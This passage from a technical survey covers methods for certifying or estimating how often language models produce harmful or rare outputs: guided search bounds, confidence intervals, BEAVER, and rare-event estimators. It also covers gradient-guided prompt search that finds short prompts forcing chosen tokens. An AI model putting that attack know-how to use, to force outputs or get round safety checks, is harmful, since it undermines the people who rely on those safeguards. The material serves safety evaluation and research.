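When harmful answers are very rare, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute only a lower bound on their probability. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt and average the model's internal vectors over each group. The difference between the averages is a direction associated with harm. Their search then extends partial answers that are fairly probable and whose vectors point in that direction. Once the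 checker flags a partial answer as harmful, the search adds its whole probability to the bound. A poor direction can make the search miss harmful answers, but the bound stays valid because it counts only flagged answers.

They compared this with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from $n$ independent trials. If none of $n$ sampled answers is harmful, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit at 95% confidence is

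$$1-0.025^{1/n}\approx\frac{3.7}{n} .$$

To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, one would need about 3.7 million harmless answers in a row.

The tests covered four prompts, two models (Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B) and ten sampling settings per prompt, with 1,000 generated tokens per setting. Random sampling found no harmful answer in any of the 40 settings, so its lower limit on the share of harmful answers was always zero. Its upper limit ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The guided search gave a positive lower limit in 38 settings, from about $4\times10^{-34}$ to $1.3\times10^{-6}$. In one setting, the share of harmful answers therefore lies between $4\times10^{-7}$ and 5.2%, with the upper limit holding at 95% confidence.

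These tests sampled from only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step, so a positive lower limit proves that the harmful answer is still possible under this truncation. A positive limit would be unsurprising under plain sampling, which can produce any string.

BEAVER compares its method with its own version of this search on 50 prompts per task, giving both the same budget of runs. On insecure code, the guided search proved 12 prompts risky for one model and 13 for another, while BEAVER proved 19 and 18. But a prompt counted as risky only if the chance of a violation exceeded 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much smaller chances, so the comparison does not show which method works better for rare outputs.

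### Confidence intervals over many prompts

To cover more than one prompt, one can draw prompts at random from a stated distribution, test each and compute a confidence interval. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used such intervals to certify how often language models give biased answers. BEAVER computes them for the share of risky prompts. Each BEAVER distribution combines a list of requests with 100 to 200 manipulative contexts per request. For insecure code, 155 of 300 random prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 45.9% to 57.4%.

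Only the lower end of that interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER leaves many prompts undecided and the calculation counts these as not risky. An upper limit has to count every prompt that BEAVER did not prove safe. For Qwen3-4B and toxic text, BEAVER proved 54 of 300 prompts risky, but 158 prompts, including those 54, were not proved safe, so the upper limit is about 58% instead of the reported 22.8%.

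The distributions in these tests contain 10,000, 4,096 and 5,000 prompts, which is few enough to check every prompt. BEAVER took an average of 0.4, 4.7 and 4.2 seconds per prompt when it processed 32 prompts at once. At that speed, a complete check of each distribution would take between one and six hours and give the exact share of provably risky prompts. Confidence intervals are more useful for distributions with too many prompts to list.

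### Estimating very rare outputs

Random testing fails when the output is so rare that no feasible sample contains it. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this case in 2024 for greedy decoding. For a distribution $D$ of prompts and a target token $t$, they wanted to estimate

$$q_t=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{the model writes } t \text{ after } x\big]$$

when $q_t$ is between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and ran each on $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, random prompts per distribution to have something to compare the estimates with. At $q_t=10^{-9}$ even this sample contains only about four hits, so the reference value itself can easily be off by half.

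Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe two kinds of method from that work. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the target and corrects for how much more often the search samples them than $D$ would. Suppose 10% of the search's samples produce the target, and each of those prompts is ten million times more likely in the search than under $D$. The estimate is then $0.1\times10^{-7}=10^{-8}$. If the search finds no such prompt, the estimate is zero, which often happened for the rarest targets.

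The second method splits each of $n$ final vectors into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder to get $n^2$ artificial vectors. This treats the two as independent, so the method can count vectors that no prompt produces, such as those combining a large target part with a remainder it never occurs with. In the tests, it tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

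Parulekar and Liu replace the rare event with a series of more common ones. They draw a population of vectors from a distribution fitted to real final vectors. They keep those with the highest margin for the target token, copy them to refill the population, and move the copies at random without letting their margin fall below the current threshold. Then they raise the threshold and repeat until the margin reaches zero. If half the vectors survive each of 30 stages, the estimate is $2^{-30}\approx10^{-9}$. The fitted distribution treats the coordinates as independent after a change of axes. Its tails were wrong for some kinds of prompt, most visibly hexadecimal text, and the estimates for those prompts were far too low.

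How to score such estimates is a problem in itself. Wu and Hilton's penalty becomes infinite when the estimate is zero. They avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody knows in a real application. Parulekar and Liu instead score an estimate $p$ of a true probability $q$ by

$$B(q\,|\,p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt ,$$

multiplied by $q^{\alpha-2}$ so that very rare and less rare events count about equally. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite at $p=0$. The rule is proper, which means that the true probability always gets the lowest penalty. With $\alpha=2$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, it matches the earlier penalty. An estimate ten times too low then costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. With $\alpha=1.5$ both cost 3.0.

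The best method depended on $\alpha$. With equal penalties, the new method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the vector-combining method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the vector-combining method had the lowest loss because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates are the worse error for an operator worried about a dangerous output. None of these estimates is a certificate, since the true probability may be higher than the estimate.

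### From random prompts to a chosen prompt

A valid upper bound on $q_t$ would not rule out an attack unless it were extremely small. Let $D$ be the uniform distribution over prompts of exactly ten tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. If $q_t=10^{-9}$, about $10^{38}$ of the $10^{47}$ prompts produce the target, and an attacker needs only one of them. Proving that no such prompt exists would require a bound below $10^{-47}$, the probability of a single prompt. Under a distribution of natural text, some gibberish prompts are far less likely than that, so the bound would have to be even smaller.

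As in the planted-secret audits, random sampling can miss an output that only a tiny fraction of prompts produce. If a billion of the $10^{47}$ prompts produced it, the probability that 4.3 billion random prompts would include one of them is about $4\times10^{-29}$. An attacker can instead use the model's gradients to move from prompts with a low margin to ones with a higher margin.

### What prompt search finds

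Finding a short prompt that produces an output proves that no certificate exists for that output. Bhargava and colleagues searched for such prompts in Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B, with a single token as the output. They fixed a passage from Wikipedia and looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the model produce the passage's true next token. They found one more than 97% of the time. For the 75 next tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. In some cases, a short prompt turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one.

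Because a search can miss prompts, these percentages are lower bounds. The targets were also favourable, since a token that fits the text starts with a fairly high logit. Later evidence on longer targets, such as the experiments by Meyer and colleagues, comes mainly from soft prompts, and finding a soft prompt doesn't show that a text prompt exists.

The result is unsurprising given the counts from the last-layer discussion. There are about $10^{42}$ ten-token prompts for every token in the vocabulary, and in most models the last layer allows nearly every token to rank first. For many single tokens, the statement "no prompt of ten tokens produces this" is false, so no sound verifier can certify it, however tight its bounds. The same applies to every target token in the rare-output tests on small models, because random sampling had already found prompts that produce it.

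Longer targets are harder to reach. The easiest way to certify that one is unreachable is to find a token in it that never ranks first at its position, but this result limits how often that works. If at most 3% of the tokens in ordinary text are like this, a 20-token passage contains at most 0.6 of them on average, so at least 40% of passages contain none. For those passages, the verifier has to consider all the positions together.

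| Method | Prompts covered | Outputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | One | Any property a program can check, in the first 16 or 32 tokens | Sound lower and upper limits |
| LLMCHECKER | One | Texts of up to 10 tokens built from the most probable tokens | Exact for the truncated process |
| Search by Nazeri and colleagues | One | Harmful answers of up to 128 tokens | Sound lower limit |
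| Confidence interval | Random draws from a stated distribution | Any property a program can check | Limits that hold with 95% confidence |
| Rare-output estimation | Random draws from a stated distribution | One next token | Estimate without a guarantee |
| Prompt search | Those the search tries | A chosen token or string | Proof that the output is reachable, if the search succeeds |
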